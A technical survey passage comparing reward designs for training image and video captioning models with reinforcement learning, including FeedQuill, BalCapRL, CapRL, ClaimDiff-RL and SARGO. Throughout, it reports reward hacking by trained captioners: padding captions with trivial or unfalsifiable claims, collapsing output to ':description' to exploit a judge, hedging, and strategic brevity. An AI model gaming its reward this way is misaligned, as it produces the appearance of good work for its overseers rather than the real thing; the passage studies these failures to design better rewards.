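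People compared 250 pairs of captions from models trained with and without this penalty. They found the penalised model's caption more relevant in 18.4% of cases and the other model's in 11.6%, and saw no difference in the rest. However, the penalty also applies to correct details missing from the references. Such omissions are less common here than with COCO, because each video had at least 20 reference captions and COCO has five per image.

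For chest X-ray reports, *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule between these two. A medical term earns credit if it also appears in the reference report and its sentence doesn't contradict that report, or if the reference entails the sentence. A neutral sentence about something the reference never mentions earns no credit and lowers precision. The reward is an F1 score, so leaving out findings also lowers it. This strictness suits radiology better than photography, because a radiologist's report is supposed to record the important findings.

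Miura and colleagues also found that inference models may transfer poorly to new kinds of text. A model trained on other medical sentences classified only 53.3% of radiology pairs correctly, and adding 6,000 rule-generated radiology pairs to its training data raised this to 77.8%. Ben-Kish and colleagues applied a general-purpose inference model to captions but didn't report its accuracy on them.

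Several newer methods keep MOCHa's pairing of accuracy and detail but rely less on what a reference caption mentions. *CCCaption* (2026) scores correctness as the share of a caption's facts that the image supports, and completeness as the share of the image's facts that the caption covers. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a vision-language model check each claim against the video, then compares the supported claims with a reference. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) measures the accuracy of long captions without human references, by locating what they describe in the image.

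*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) reports that models trained on their own outputs still often hallucinate less by making fewer valid claims, unless the reward is fine-grained. MOCHa's adequacy term was meant to prevent this. The paper's remedy includes a dataset that labels objects from a large vocabulary as present or absent in each image. If the bench were labelled absent, mentioning it would be an error even if no reference caption had ruled it out.

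## FeedQuill and BalCapRL, scoring precision and coverage claim by claim

A caption can be wrong even if every object it names is in the picture. Suppose a photograph shows a woman throwing a yellow frisbee to a brown dog, and a model writes "A woman throws a red frisbee to two brown dogs". The caption's CHAIR_i is 0 because it names no absent objects, but the colour of the frisbee and the number of dogs are wrong. FeedQuill and BalCapRL, two reward designs from 2025 and 2026, penalise such errors by scoring atomic claims instead of objects.

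A language model splits the caption being scored into short claims, such as "there is a frisbee", "the frisbee is red" and "the woman is throwing the frisbee". A vision-language model checks each claim against the image, and precision is the share it judges true. To measure coverage, a language model splits a reference caption in the same way and checks off the claims that the caption being scored mentions or implies. Checking claims against the image can catch an invented bench even when the reference caption doesn't mention one, a case that MOCHa's reward missed.

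How a caption is split into claims affects its score. If the model invents a green car behind the dog, the splitter may produce three false claims: there is a car, it is green, and it is behind the dog. An object-based score would count the car once. Claim-level precision therefore penalises an invented object more when the caption describes it in detail.

### DCScore

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, introduced both a claim-level measure, DCScore, and FeedQuill, a training method based on the same idea. The group, at ByteDance, computes DCScore on 400 images with very detailed human-curated descriptions. People split these reference descriptions into claims, and GPT-4o splits, matches and verifies the claims in the model's caption. The two parts of the score are

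precision = (true claims) / (all claims in the caption)

coverage = (matched claims + E) / (reference claims + E)

where E is the number of true claims that the reference lacks. Adding E to both lines gives the caption credit for correct details that the reference omits. The program combines precision and coverage into an F1 score, once for all claims and once for only those that directly describe the image, and averages the two.

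Suppose a caption makes eight claims. Six are true, and five of those match a reference with 20 claims. Precision is 0.75, coverage is 6/21, or 0.29, and F1 is 0.41. If the caption then adds ten true but trivial claims that the reference doesn't contain, precision rises to 0.89, coverage to 0.52 and F1 to 0.65, although the caption covers no more of the reference. A model can therefore raise its DCScore by padding a caption with safe statements.

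The ByteDance group compared DCScore with human ratings of 500 captions and found a correlation of 0.66, against 0.42 for the best earlier measure. The correlation fell to 0.62 without the credit for details missing from the reference. The paper gives the number of raters as "X", apparently an unfilled placeholder, so it is hard to judge how reliable the ratings are.

### FeedQuill's two reward models

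FeedQuill does not use DCScore itself as the reward. Ye, Zeng and colleagues sampled several responses to each request, split them into claims, and had several open vision-language models answer whether each claim was correct. They then built two sets of preference pairs. In the first, the preferred response is the one with the larger share of correct claims. In the second, it is the one with more claims. They trained a separate reward model on each set, by default with 200,000 pairs, and used PPO to maximise

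reward = precision score + 0.5 × richness score

The richness score is a proxy for coverage that needs no reference caption, but as described, it counts false claims as well as true ones.

An experiment with each reward alone shows why the group combined them. LLaVA-W is a test of open-ended conversation about images:

| Reward | DCScore, 7B | LLaVA-W, 7B | DCScore, 13B | LLaVA-W, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
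| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 24.5 | 65.3 | 25.6 | 72.8 |
| Precision only | 25.2 | 67.3 | 26.2 | 74.3 |
| Richness only | 10.0 | 46.2 | 15.1 | 56.9 |
| Both | 34.5 | 76.0 | 37.7 | 78.3 |

Rewarding richness alone more than halved the smaller model's DCScore, presumably because the model could raise its reward by making claims whether or not they were true. Rewarding precision alone did no visible harm, unlike training on CHAIR, but it raised the score by only 0.7 points. The group does not report precision and coverage separately for these runs, so that small gain could combine a large rise in precision with a fall in coverage. With both rewards, extra claims increased the reward only if enough of them were true, and the score rose by 10 points.

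The learned reward models probably helped to balance precision and coverage. The two models were trained on preference pairs, and their scores are on more similar scales than precision and the raw number of claims. If the reward had been precision plus half the number of claims, each new claim would have added 0.5 points, while precision can never change by more than 1. Writing more would almost always have raised the reward.

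DCScore also depended on which models produced the responses in the preference pairs. The 13B model scored 26.3 when the pairs contained only its own responses, 34.8 with only responses from other models, and 37.7 with both. Responses from a single model may differ too little in detail for the reward model to learn much about richness.

FeedQuill also reduced object hallucination. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions naming an absent object fell from 47.8% to 5.1%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 25.3% to 2.6%. Ye, Zeng and colleagues do not report object coverage with these figures, but the higher DCScore makes it unlikely that the model improved just by saying less. In the same comparison, RLAIF-V, which penalises the number of false statements, named an absent object in 8.5% of captions but had a DCScore of only 28.2.

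The name FeedQuill now refers to more than one reward. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) uses a version for comparison that rewards the harmonic mean of claim-level precision and coverage, the same formula that Nguyen and colleagues used for objects. This version saves computation by checking the claims from all the candidate captions for an image in a single call to the vision-language model.

A related method, *SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), divides captions into sets of objects, attributes and relations instead of sentences. A model writes a caption and then corrects it, and a parser extracts these sets from both versions and from a reference. The reward rises when the model adds something in the reference or removes something absent from it, and falls when the model adds an unsupported object or attribute or removes a correct one. Including these deductions raised Qwen2-VL-7B's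 object precision from 77.5% to 80.2% but lowered its coverage from 67.6% to 66.0%. Supervised training alone had given similar precision (80.5%) but lower coverage (62.2%), so the full reward mainly taught the model to add correct objects. Because a correct detail missing from the reference can lower the reward, people revised the 6,500 training captions until each mentioned at least 80% of the objects in its image.

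### BalCapRL's three rewards

FeedQuill's richness reward does not check whether a caption covers the important parts of an image, and neither of its rewards measures how well the caption reads. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, addressed both problems. The group, at Apple, scores each caption on three things:

- precision, the share of its claims that are true and describe something visible;
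- coverage, the share of the reference caption's claims that it mentions or implies;
- language quality, the average of ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence.

GPT-5-mini wrote the reference captions for about 90,000 images. During training, GPT-4o-mini splits each new caption into claims, checks them and rates the language. This avoids training reward models, but every new caption must be judged. With eight captions per image, that means about 720,000 judgements per pass through the data. The main runs took 24 to 46 hours on eight graphics cards.

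The Apple group left out the KL penalty because training was more stable without it, so the language score has to discourage captions that read like lists. The judge is told to penalise repetition, overloaded sentences and lists of facts.

### The pointability rule

A precision reward can encourage padding as well as brevity. As with objects, adding a claim raises precision whenever the judge is more likely to accept it than the average claim already in the caption. A judge will usually accept a sentence such as "the lighting adds depth to the scene" because it is hard to call false.

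BalCapRL gives no credit for such sentences. It has the judge ask of each claim, "Could a person physically point to this thing in the image?" Claims that pass include a car, a red door, a position on the left and a sign reading "STOP". Claims such as "adds depth", "contrasting nicely" and "inviting the viewer" fail. A claim that fails counts as incorrect even if it is true.

Suppose a caption makes ten claims and eight are true, so its precision is 0.8. Adding ten sentences of agreeable commentary would raise precision to 18/20, or 0.9, if the judge accepted them all. Under the pointability rule, none of those sentences counts as correct, so precision falls to 8/20, or 0.4.

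Ye, Saveris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without the rule. Its DCScore rose from 43.3 to 52.0 with the rule and fell to 39.2 without it. For a photograph of three stone blocks, the model trained without the rule wrote a long paragraph full of remarks about balance, harmony and tranquillity. The model trained with the rule described the shape and surface of each stone, but still included some empty commentary, calling the composition "simple yet striking".

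The rule lists "happy" and "family" as claims that fail, although a blind user might want to know that a photograph shows a happy family. The group acknowledges that the reward may undervalue reasonable inferences. For evaluation, it uses a looser version of the rule that accepts claims with visible evidence, such as calling someone in a wedding dress and veil a bride. BalCapRL has no separate penalty for hedging, but ClaimDiff-RL adds one.

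### Normalising each reward separately

With several rewards, ordinary GRPO adds them up for each caption and then compares the totals within the group. BalCapRL first calculates an advantage for each reward separately, dividing by that reward's own standard deviation, and then adds the results. The following example uses three captions and only two rewards, with equal weights:

| Caption | Precision | Coverage | Sum | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised first |
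|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.71 | +0.22 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | +0.71 | +1.88 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.41 | −2.10 |

Captions A and B have the same total, so ordinary GRPO reinforces them equally. But B has better coverage than all the others, and its precision is nearly as high as A's. Precision varies much more than coverage in this group, so it dominates the total. Normalising precision and coverage separately puts them on the same scale, so B gets a much larger advantage than A.

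This normalisation can also magnify small differences. If B's coverage were 0.31 instead of 0.4, its normalised coverage score would be the same, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the difference. A single mistake by the judge in matching claims could then have a large effect on training.

In the Apple group's experiment, separate normalisation was nevertheless essential. With summed rewards, the model's DCScore fell to 38.0 and its captions became about a quarter shorter than the original model's. The group weighted the three rewards equally in this test, but in the main runs it gave precision a weight of 0.1 and coverage and language quality 0.3 each, because this worked better.

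### Results

Ye, Saveris and colleagues tested captions in three ways. DCScore measures precision and coverage, CaptionQA measures how well a text-only model can answer questions about an image from its caption, and CapArena compares captions with those of other models. Higher is better for all three. The paper doesn't state whether caption length is in words or tokens:

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
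|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.0 | 46.4 | −94.0 | 74 |
| with FeedQuill | 34.5 | – | – | – |
| with BalCapRL | 36.6 | 55.4 | −65.0 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| with CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| with BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 74.9 | 13.7 | 136 |
| with BalCapRL | 53.4 | 79.1 | 28.5 | 192 |

BalCapRL improved all three models on every test, and their captions became longer. Its 2-point lead over FeedQuill is less certain, because the FeedQuill score comes from the ByteDance paper and the two groups' measurements don't quite agree. The groups scored the original LLaVA at 24.5 and 23.0, and GPT-4o at 53.4 and 45.8. Relative to each group's own starting score, FeedQuill gained 10.0 points and BalCapRL gained 13.6.

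None of these tests measures hallucination alone. DCScore can rise because a caption makes fewer false claims or because it covers more, and the Apple group reports neither precision nor CHAIR separately. Its published examples still contain errors. For a photograph of a statue with a bird on its head, the trained 3B model describes a gloved hand reaching towards the bird, but according to the human description the hand is made of stone.

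The group also removed each reward in turn from the training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, again with equal weights:

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without coverage | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without language quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Without the precision reward, DCScore fell below the original model's, but CapArena, which compares whole captions, hardly changed. Such comparisons may therefore miss a large loss of accuracy. Removing the coverage reward made captions shorter but had surprisingly little effect on DCScore. The benefit of this reward also depends on the reference captions. With older references written by GPT-4V, DCScore was 46.8, lower than with no coverage reward.

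### Limits on caption length

One reason the model could do without the coverage reward is that BalCapRL also limits caption length in both directions. If a caption has fewer than half or more than twice as many tokens as the reference, its language score becomes zero. Within those limits, length has no direct effect on the reward. Ye, Saveris and colleagues tested several versions on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with the limits given as multiples of the reference length:

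| Length rule | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| None | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Upper limit of 3 only | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 | 121 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 |
| 0.5 to 4 | 55.4 | 75.9 | −54.0 | 322 |
| Gradual penalty | 52.7 | 72.7 | −33.0 | 90 |

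Without a length rule, captions became almost 40% shorter than the original model's and DCScore fell, even though the reward included coverage. An upper limit alone made no difference. Adding a lower limit of half the reference length corrected the problem, and DCScore rose to 52.0 with both that limit and an upper limit of twice the reference length.

The group suggests that the model wrote short captions to avoid hallucinating, but the previous experiment points to the language score instead. Removing the language reward also removed the length limits, which act only through the language score, yet captions grew to 375 with only precision and coverage in the reward. The model wrote less when the language score was present without limits, probably because short captions are easier to make clear and fluent, so precision and language quality together outweighed coverage.

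Looser upper limits raised DCScore slightly but made captions much longer and lowered their CapArena scores. Small differences in CapArena scores mean little, however, because what appears to be the same set-up, with limits of 0.5 and 2, scored −12.0 in one of the group's tables and −19.0 in another.

The effect of the gradual penalty, which grows as a caption moves further outside the limits, is harder to explain. It produced captions with a length of 90, barely longer than with no length rule, but a DCScore almost 14 points higher. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how much correct information a caption contains. A lower limit can't ensure coverage, since a model could reach it by repeating itself or adding trivial details. Here the lower limit works in combination with rewards that discourage repetition and empty commentary.

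### CapRL and captions written for answering questions

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measures a caption's usefulness directly, by having a language model that cannot see the image use the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about it. The reward is the share of correct answers. A larger vision-language model writes the questions in advance, and a smaller one filters them, keeping only those it answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

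This reward penalises omissions, because the language model can't find the colour of a frisbee in a caption that doesn't mention it. But it penalises a false claim only if the claim leads to a wrong answer. Xing and colleagues found that even one question per image was enough to get most of the improvement, so the reward may depend on one detail in a long caption.

The reward can also encourage guessing. Suppose a question has four options and the language model would choose correctly 25% of the time without help. If the captioning model can't read a sign clearly but has a 40% chance of guessing the word, including the guess raises the expected reward. A reward that added one point for a true claim and subtracted one for a false claim would discourage the same guess.

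In the Apple group's tests, CapRL gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B the highest CaptionQA score of any 3B model, 82.6, but tripled its caption length from 131 to 403. Its DCScore rose by 5 points, but its CapArena score fell by 17. For a photograph of a carved pumpkin, the trained model wrote a numbered list that mentioned paper or cardboard hair, a possible resemblance to a duck, and a label with the number 4. None of these are in the human description. Its caption for the statue mentioned a birthmark and black spots that were "possibly ants or insects".

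Xing and colleagues used questions instead of a model that rates the whole caption because such ratings were easy to exploit. When the judge was UnifiedReward, a model trained to score images and text, captions shrank until the captioning model wrote only ":description". They attribute this to UnifiedReward's training on short captions for image generators. When the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the captioning model learned to write long passages unrelated to the image.

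## ClaimDiff-RL, overall scores against itemised errors

Splitting every caption into claims and checking each one takes a lot of computation. It is simpler to have a strong model look at the image and rate the whole caption from 0 to 10, and a single rating can cover both false and missing details. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compared this kind of reward with one built from a list of specific errors, using the same captioner, images and judge. With overall ratings, the captioner hallucinated less, but it also left out more and wrote much shorter captions. The itemised rewards largely avoided these side effects, and adjusting their weights gave some control over the balance between false and missing details.

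### Four rewards for the same captioner

The captioner was Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open vision-language model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on long captions that Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote for 2 million images. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 of those images, sampling eight captions per image. They repeated this second stage with each reward and compared the models after 200 training steps, because further training made the results worse.

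Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the judge in every run. For two of the rewards, it scored the caption as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divided by 10. One of these rewards also gave the judge a reference caption written by Gemini, while the other gave it only the image and the caption being scored. Both prompts include coverage of the important content among the criteria, along with instructions not to reward length by itself and to penalise hallucination more than omission.

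For the two itemised rewards, the judge compares the new caption with Gemini's reference and lists their differences. It checks each difference against the image and decides whether one, both or neither of the captions is right. It then records each error in either caption, with its type (such as a wrong count) and severity. Severity is 3 for false claims, 2 for missing or incomplete details, and 1 for errors of style or tone.

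The judge uses the reference caption as a guide to what to check and the image to determine which caption is right. A correct detail missing from the reference therefore doesn't count as an error, which avoids the problem Fact-RLHF had with gaps in human captions. But the judge will probably miss a detail that both captions leave out.

### From a list of errors to a reward

The program adds up the severity weights of the errors in each caption. By default, the weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6 for the three levels. Write A for the total in the new caption, B for the total in the reference and D for the number of differences. The two rewards are

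relative reward = 1/2 − 1/2 × (A − B) / (1.6 × D)

actor-only reward = 1 − A / (1.6 × D)

where 1.6 is the largest weight, and the program keeps the fraction in the relative reward between −1 and 1. "Actor" is the paper's term for the captioner in training. The relative reward is above 0.5 if the new caption has less serious errors in total than the reference. The actor-only reward ignores the reference's errors.

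Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a blue jacket throwing a yellow frisbee to a dog, with a bench and one child in the background. The captioner writes "A woman throws a red frisbee to a dog near a bench". The reference is "A woman in a blue jacket throws a yellow frisbee to a dog while two children watch". The judge might list four differences:

| Difference | New caption | Weight | Reference | Weight |
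|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the frisbee | Wrong | 1.60 | Right | 0 |
| Blue jacket | Left out | 1.25 | Right | 0 |
| Bench | Right | 0 | Left out | 1.25 |
| Number of children | Left out | 1.25 | Wrong | 1.60 |
| Total | | 4.10 | | 2.85 |

The relative reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.25/6.4, or 0.40, and the actor-only reward is 1 − 4.1/6.4, or 0.36. If the captioner had left out the frisbee's colour instead of getting it wrong, the rewards would be 0.43 and 0.41. If it had given the right colour, the two captions would agree on that point, leaving three differences and rewards of 0.54 and 0.48.

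Leaving out the bench would lower the rewards to 0.24 and 0.15, even though the reference doesn't mention it, because the bench is the only difference on which the new caption had no error. Both rewards therefore encourage the captioner to include correct details that the reference lacks.

They differ in how sure the captioner needs to be. Suppose it could add a detail that is absent from the reference and correct with probability p. Under the actor-only reward, the addition raises the expected reward if

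p > current reward

which is the same kind of rule as for precision. Under the relative reward, the reference also loses 1.25 for omitting the detail if it is real, assuming the judge counts the omission, and the condition becomes

p > 1.12 × current reward

The two current rewards, actor-only and relative, can differ widely. Suppose two captions differ on four points, with one false claim in each caption and both captions right on the other two points. The actor-only reward is then 0.75, but the relative reward is 0.5. To include an extra detail, the captioner would need to be 75% sure of it under the actor-only reward but only 56% sure under the relative one. This fits the researchers' finding that the relative reward produced the longest captions and the actor-only reward made the model more cautious.

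The formulas also let a captioner dilute its mistakes with trivia, because each safe, correct detail that the reference lacks adds a difference without an error. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem, in which a captioner could raise its score with correct but redundant details. Its reward gives half credit for correct claims that the reference lacks, but prevents this padding by capping how many of them can count towards coverage. ClaimDiff-RL has no such cap.

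When the judge lists no differences, D is zero and the program assigns a fixed neutral reward, because full marks would favour short or non-committal captions in which the judge finds nothing to dispute. A caption that matches a good reference on every point therefore doesn't get the highest reward. Points of agreement don't count towards D, so if the judge lists only one difference and the new caption contains a false claim there, both rewards are zero, however much of the caption is right.

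### Fewer hallucinations and shorter captions

Under the overall ratings, the reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter, especially when the judge had no reference. To measure what the captions lost, the researchers compared them with human-written captions of 160 images. Gemini counted a claim as a hallucination if the image contradicted it, and a fact as missing if only the human caption included it. The overall ratings reduced hallucinations quickly but substantially increased missing facts. The relative reward kept missing facts low, and the actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in missing facts.

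Missing facts increased even though the test prompt asked for a description of 200 to 300 words. The training prompt had only asked the model to describe the image in detail.

The researchers also used Capability, a public benchmark that scores captions on nine aspects of an image. These are F1 scores, averaged over all nine and for four of them:

| Training | Average | Number of objects | Object category | Spatial relations | Camera angle |
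|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 | 81.2 | 57.9 | 63.8 |
| Overall score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 74.8 | 55.6 | 67.3 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 79.8 | 57.2 | 66.3 |
| Itemised, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 79.5 | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| Itemised, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 | 82.8 | 64.2 | 67.0 |

The overall rating without a reference lowered the object-count score by 13 points, while the camera-angle score rose and the style score, which the table omits, barely changed. A short caption can still mention that a photo was taken from above, but it has less space to say how many chairs are in the room.

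The relative reward improved the average by 2 points. The researchers point out that the model trained with it beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the number of objects, spatial relations and scenes. It led by at most 1.4 points, and Gemini's average was still higher, at 75.7.

The loss of detail didn't show up in tests of visual question answering. The fine-tuned model averaged 58.2 over five such benchmarks before reinforcement learning. It averaged 61.3 after training on the overall rating with a reference, 60.7 with the actor-only reward and 63.5 with the relative reward. So the model trained on the overall rating answered questions slightly better than the actor-only model, even though it had learned to leave more out of its captions. Part of these gains was recovery, because fine-tuning on Gemini's captions had lowered the average from 66.9.

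### Why an overall score favoured saying less

The instruction to penalise hallucination more than omission probably contributed to the shorter captions. The itemised judge also penalises hallucination more, but with fixed weights of 1.25 for an omission and 1.6 for a false claim. The overall judge has no fixed weights, so the extra penalty for a hallucination can vary from one caption to the next.

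Omissions are also easy to overlook. To find one, the judge has to search the image for things the caption doesn't mention, whereas a false claim appears in the caption itself. The researchers had Gemini assess the same captions with and without human captions to compare them against. Without the human captions, the average number of missing facts it found per caption fell by 45%, from 0.80 to 0.44, and the average number of hallucinations fell by 36%, from 1.52 to 0.97. If the reward judge had the same weakness, that would help explain why captions shrank most in the run without a reference.

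However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of itemising. The prompts for the overall ratings require the score first and then one short sentence of explanation, while the itemised judge has to write out every difference and check it against the image. Gemini may do some reasoning before it answers in either case, but the itemised prompt ensures a more thorough check. None of the four rewards uses a judge that lists the errors first and then gives an overall rating, which would have shown whether the form of the reward mattered or just the amount of checking.

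Training on overall ratings can make captions shorter or longer, depending on the judge. Xing and colleagues tried two judges, one that preferred short captions and one that preferred long ones. They measured the results by having a text-only model answer questions from the captions. The original Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 39.9 on average. Training with the judge that preferred short captions lowered this to 38.4, while training with the other judge raised it to 42.5. Their question-based reward raised it further, to 48.3. This kind of test can miss false details, so the 42.5 doesn't mean that the longer captions were more accurate.

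How an overall rating changes captions therefore depends on the judge's preferences, which are hard to know before training. Splitting the score into separate rewards can still skew captions. *BalCapRL* limits caption length because a model could write too much to raise coverage or too little to protect precision.

### Penalties for hedging

A captioner can also avoid false claims by being vague. If it can't tell whether an awning is red or orange, it can write "a red or orange awning", which is hard to call false. ClaimDiff-RL discourages this in two ways.

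The first is a rule for the judge, which counts "red or orange" and "possibly red" as errors if the image clearly shows that the awning is red. The judge prompt's suggested error types for these hedges include hallucinated colour, so a hedge can be penalised as heavily as a wrong answer. The captioner then does better by giving its best guess, which may be right. If the image is unclear, the judge may accept the hedge.

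According to the paper, the judge also counts it as an error when a caption repeats something without adding information. But the judge prompt in the appendix has no rule about repetition, so Gemini may not have penalised it consistently.

The second measure is a penalty that the program applies without looking at the image. It counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears", "might be", "some kind of" and "hard to tell", along with either-or descriptions of colours, objects and numbers. Each caption may contain one such phrase per 90 words, rounded down. Beyond that quota, the program computes

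new reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × excess phrases)

A 200-word caption has a quota of two phrases. A third would reduce its reward by about 10%, and seven in total would reduce it by 39%. The researchers did not tune the penalty coefficient of 0.1.

They tested the penalty by training with the relative reward with and without it. The last column shows how many more errors the model's captions contained than Gemini's reference captions, on a separate set of 3,000 images:

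| Training | Hedging phrases per 100 words | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption | Errors above Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 1.75 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The penalty halved the rate of hedging, bringing it just below the quota of 1.1 phrases per 100 words. Hallucinations also fell slightly, although a model that can't hedge might be expected to make more false claims. The model did worse in the comparison with Gemini's captions, so the penalty may have reduced caption quality in some way. All the changes except the drop in hedging are small enough that they could be due to chance. Without the hedging rate from before reinforcement learning, the test can't show whether the relative reward taught the model to hedge or the model already did so.

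A list of phrases is a crude way to detect hedging. The list includes "around", which also appears in "a fence around the garden", where it isn't a hedge. The researchers describe a filter for harmless uses of "or" but not for other words. The penalty also applies to honest uncertainty. "About 40 people" may be the best description of a crowd, and someone who can't see a blurred photo may want to know that the captioner is unsure. The quota allows a few such phrases, but it depends only on the caption's length, and a dark or blurred image may need more of them than a clear one.

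### What the severity weights change

The researchers trained three versions with the relative reward, changing only the severity weights. None of them used the hedging penalty:

| Weights for minor errors, omissions and false claims | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption | Errors above Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
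| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

With equal weights, leaving out the colour of the frisbee is penalised as much as getting it wrong. If the reference gives the colour, the captioner should always guess, because a guess might be right and is never penalised more than leaving it out. The equal-weight version had the fewest missing facts and the most hallucinations.

The default weights removed about two hallucinations for each additional missing fact. The stronger weights removed further hallucinations at a slightly lower rate, 1.75 for each additional missing fact. The researchers chose the default weights, which also gave the smallest gap to Gemini's captions.

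The last step is surprisingly large. Whether a captioner guesses should depend mostly on the penalty for an omission relative to the penalty for a false claim. That ratio falls from 1 to 0.78 with the default weights and only slightly further, to 0.75, with the stronger ones, yet hallucinations fell by another 0.28 per caption. Random variation between training runs could account for some of this, and there are too few results to predict what other weights would do. But they show that changing the weights can shift the balance between omissions and false claims considerably, even with the same judge and instructions.

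### How reliable the judge is

Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the captions for fine-tuning and the references for reinforcement learning, assigned the rewards, and then counted the hallucinations and missing facts in the test. Its mistakes could therefore go unnoticed at every stage. For example, if it tends to mistake certain shadows for dogs, its reference captions may mention a dog that isn't there, the reward may favour captions that repeat the error, and the test may not count it as a hallucination.

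The human captions provide a partial check because people decided which facts a caption should contain, so Gemini's omissions don't shorten that list. But when a model's caption contradicts the human one or adds something to it, Gemini judges whether the image supports the claim. If it can't determine this, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination. A vague caption could therefore get a lower hallucination count than a specific one that is equally accurate.

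To check Gemini's judgements, three human experts examined about 300 of its labels from roughly 100 captions and found 87% of them correct, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That accuracy is good enough to detect large differences between models, but about one label in eight is still wrong. The experts only checked labels that Gemini had produced, so the audit doesn't show how many errors Gemini missed.

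The researchers also had GPT-5.2 assess captions from three models for the same 160 images. They compared the two judges' counts using rank correlation, which is 1 if both judges put the captions in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated:

| Captions | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| All three models | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Relative reward | 0.45 | 0.27 |
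| Actor-only reward | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Agreement on missing facts is weak, even though both judges had the same human caption. Whether an omission matters is partly a matter of judgement, and one judge may count "two red chairs by the window" as one missing fact while the other counts three. Without the human captions, the overall correlations fell to 0.38 for hallucinations and 0.28 for missing facts. This drop supports using a reference in the reward, but the weaker agreement on missing facts means that the reward's signal is noisier for omissions than for false claims.

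The two judges agreed less about captions from the trained models. The researchers say this is because training removed the obvious errors and left subtler ones, on which judges are more likely to differ. That is plausible, but agreement would also fall if the captioner had learned to make errors that Gemini overlooks and GPT-5.2 detects. Comparing the average number of errors GPT-5.2 found before and after training would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report only the correlations.

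ClaimDiff-RL concludes from this agreement that its main result doesn't depend on a single judge. But a correlation between counts for individual captions doesn't show that both judges would rank the models in the same order, and the comparison with GPT-5.2 left out both models trained on overall ratings. The claim that those models omit more therefore rests on Gemini's counts, the shorter captions and the Capability results. The strongest support is the 13-point drop in the score for the number of objects, because it comes from a benchmark that other researchers built.

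## SARGO, a reward that charges for lost coverage

ClaimDiff-RL relied on a judge to identify what a caption left out, and two judges often disagreed about omissions. SARGO, a method by Li and colleagues, counts omissions with a program instead. It lowers the reward when a caption covers fewer annotated objects than the untrained model's caption for the same image. On AMBER, it halved the share of named objects that were absent from the image, and coverage rose slightly. Much of that result depended on a second change, which divides the reward unevenly among a caption's words.

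The group trained three open models, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-4B, on 10,000 images from COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels background regions such as sky and grass. Each model trained for one pass over the images, which took only about 156 updates of 64 images each.

### The terms of the reward

A program matches the words in a caption to COCO's 80 categories and counts each category once, so repeating an object earns no extra reward. As in CHAIR, the trusted list combines COCO's object labels with the objects named in human captions. The reward does not use the background labels.

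The first term measures hallucination:

accuracy = 1 − 0.7 × (absent categories / mentioned categories) − 0.3 × (1 if any category is absent, otherwise 0)

The first deduction is CHAIR_i and the second is CHAIR_s applied to a single caption, so the first false object in a caption lowers the reward more than later ones do.

For coverage, write C for the new caption's coverage and C₀ for the coverage of the untrained model's caption:

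loss = (C₀ − C) / C₀ if C is lower than C₀, otherwise 0

gain = (C − C₀) / (1 − C₀) if C is higher than C₀, otherwise 0

coverage shortfall = 0.5 + 0.5 × √loss − 0.5 × gain

The shortfall is 0 for a caption that names every annotated object, 0.5 for one that only matches the original, and 1 for one that names none.

A gate then reduces the credit for accuracy in proportion to the coverage lost:

accuracy shortfall = 1 − (1 − loss) × accuracy

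The total is

reward = Q × (1 − √((accuracy shortfall² + coverage shortfall²) / 2))

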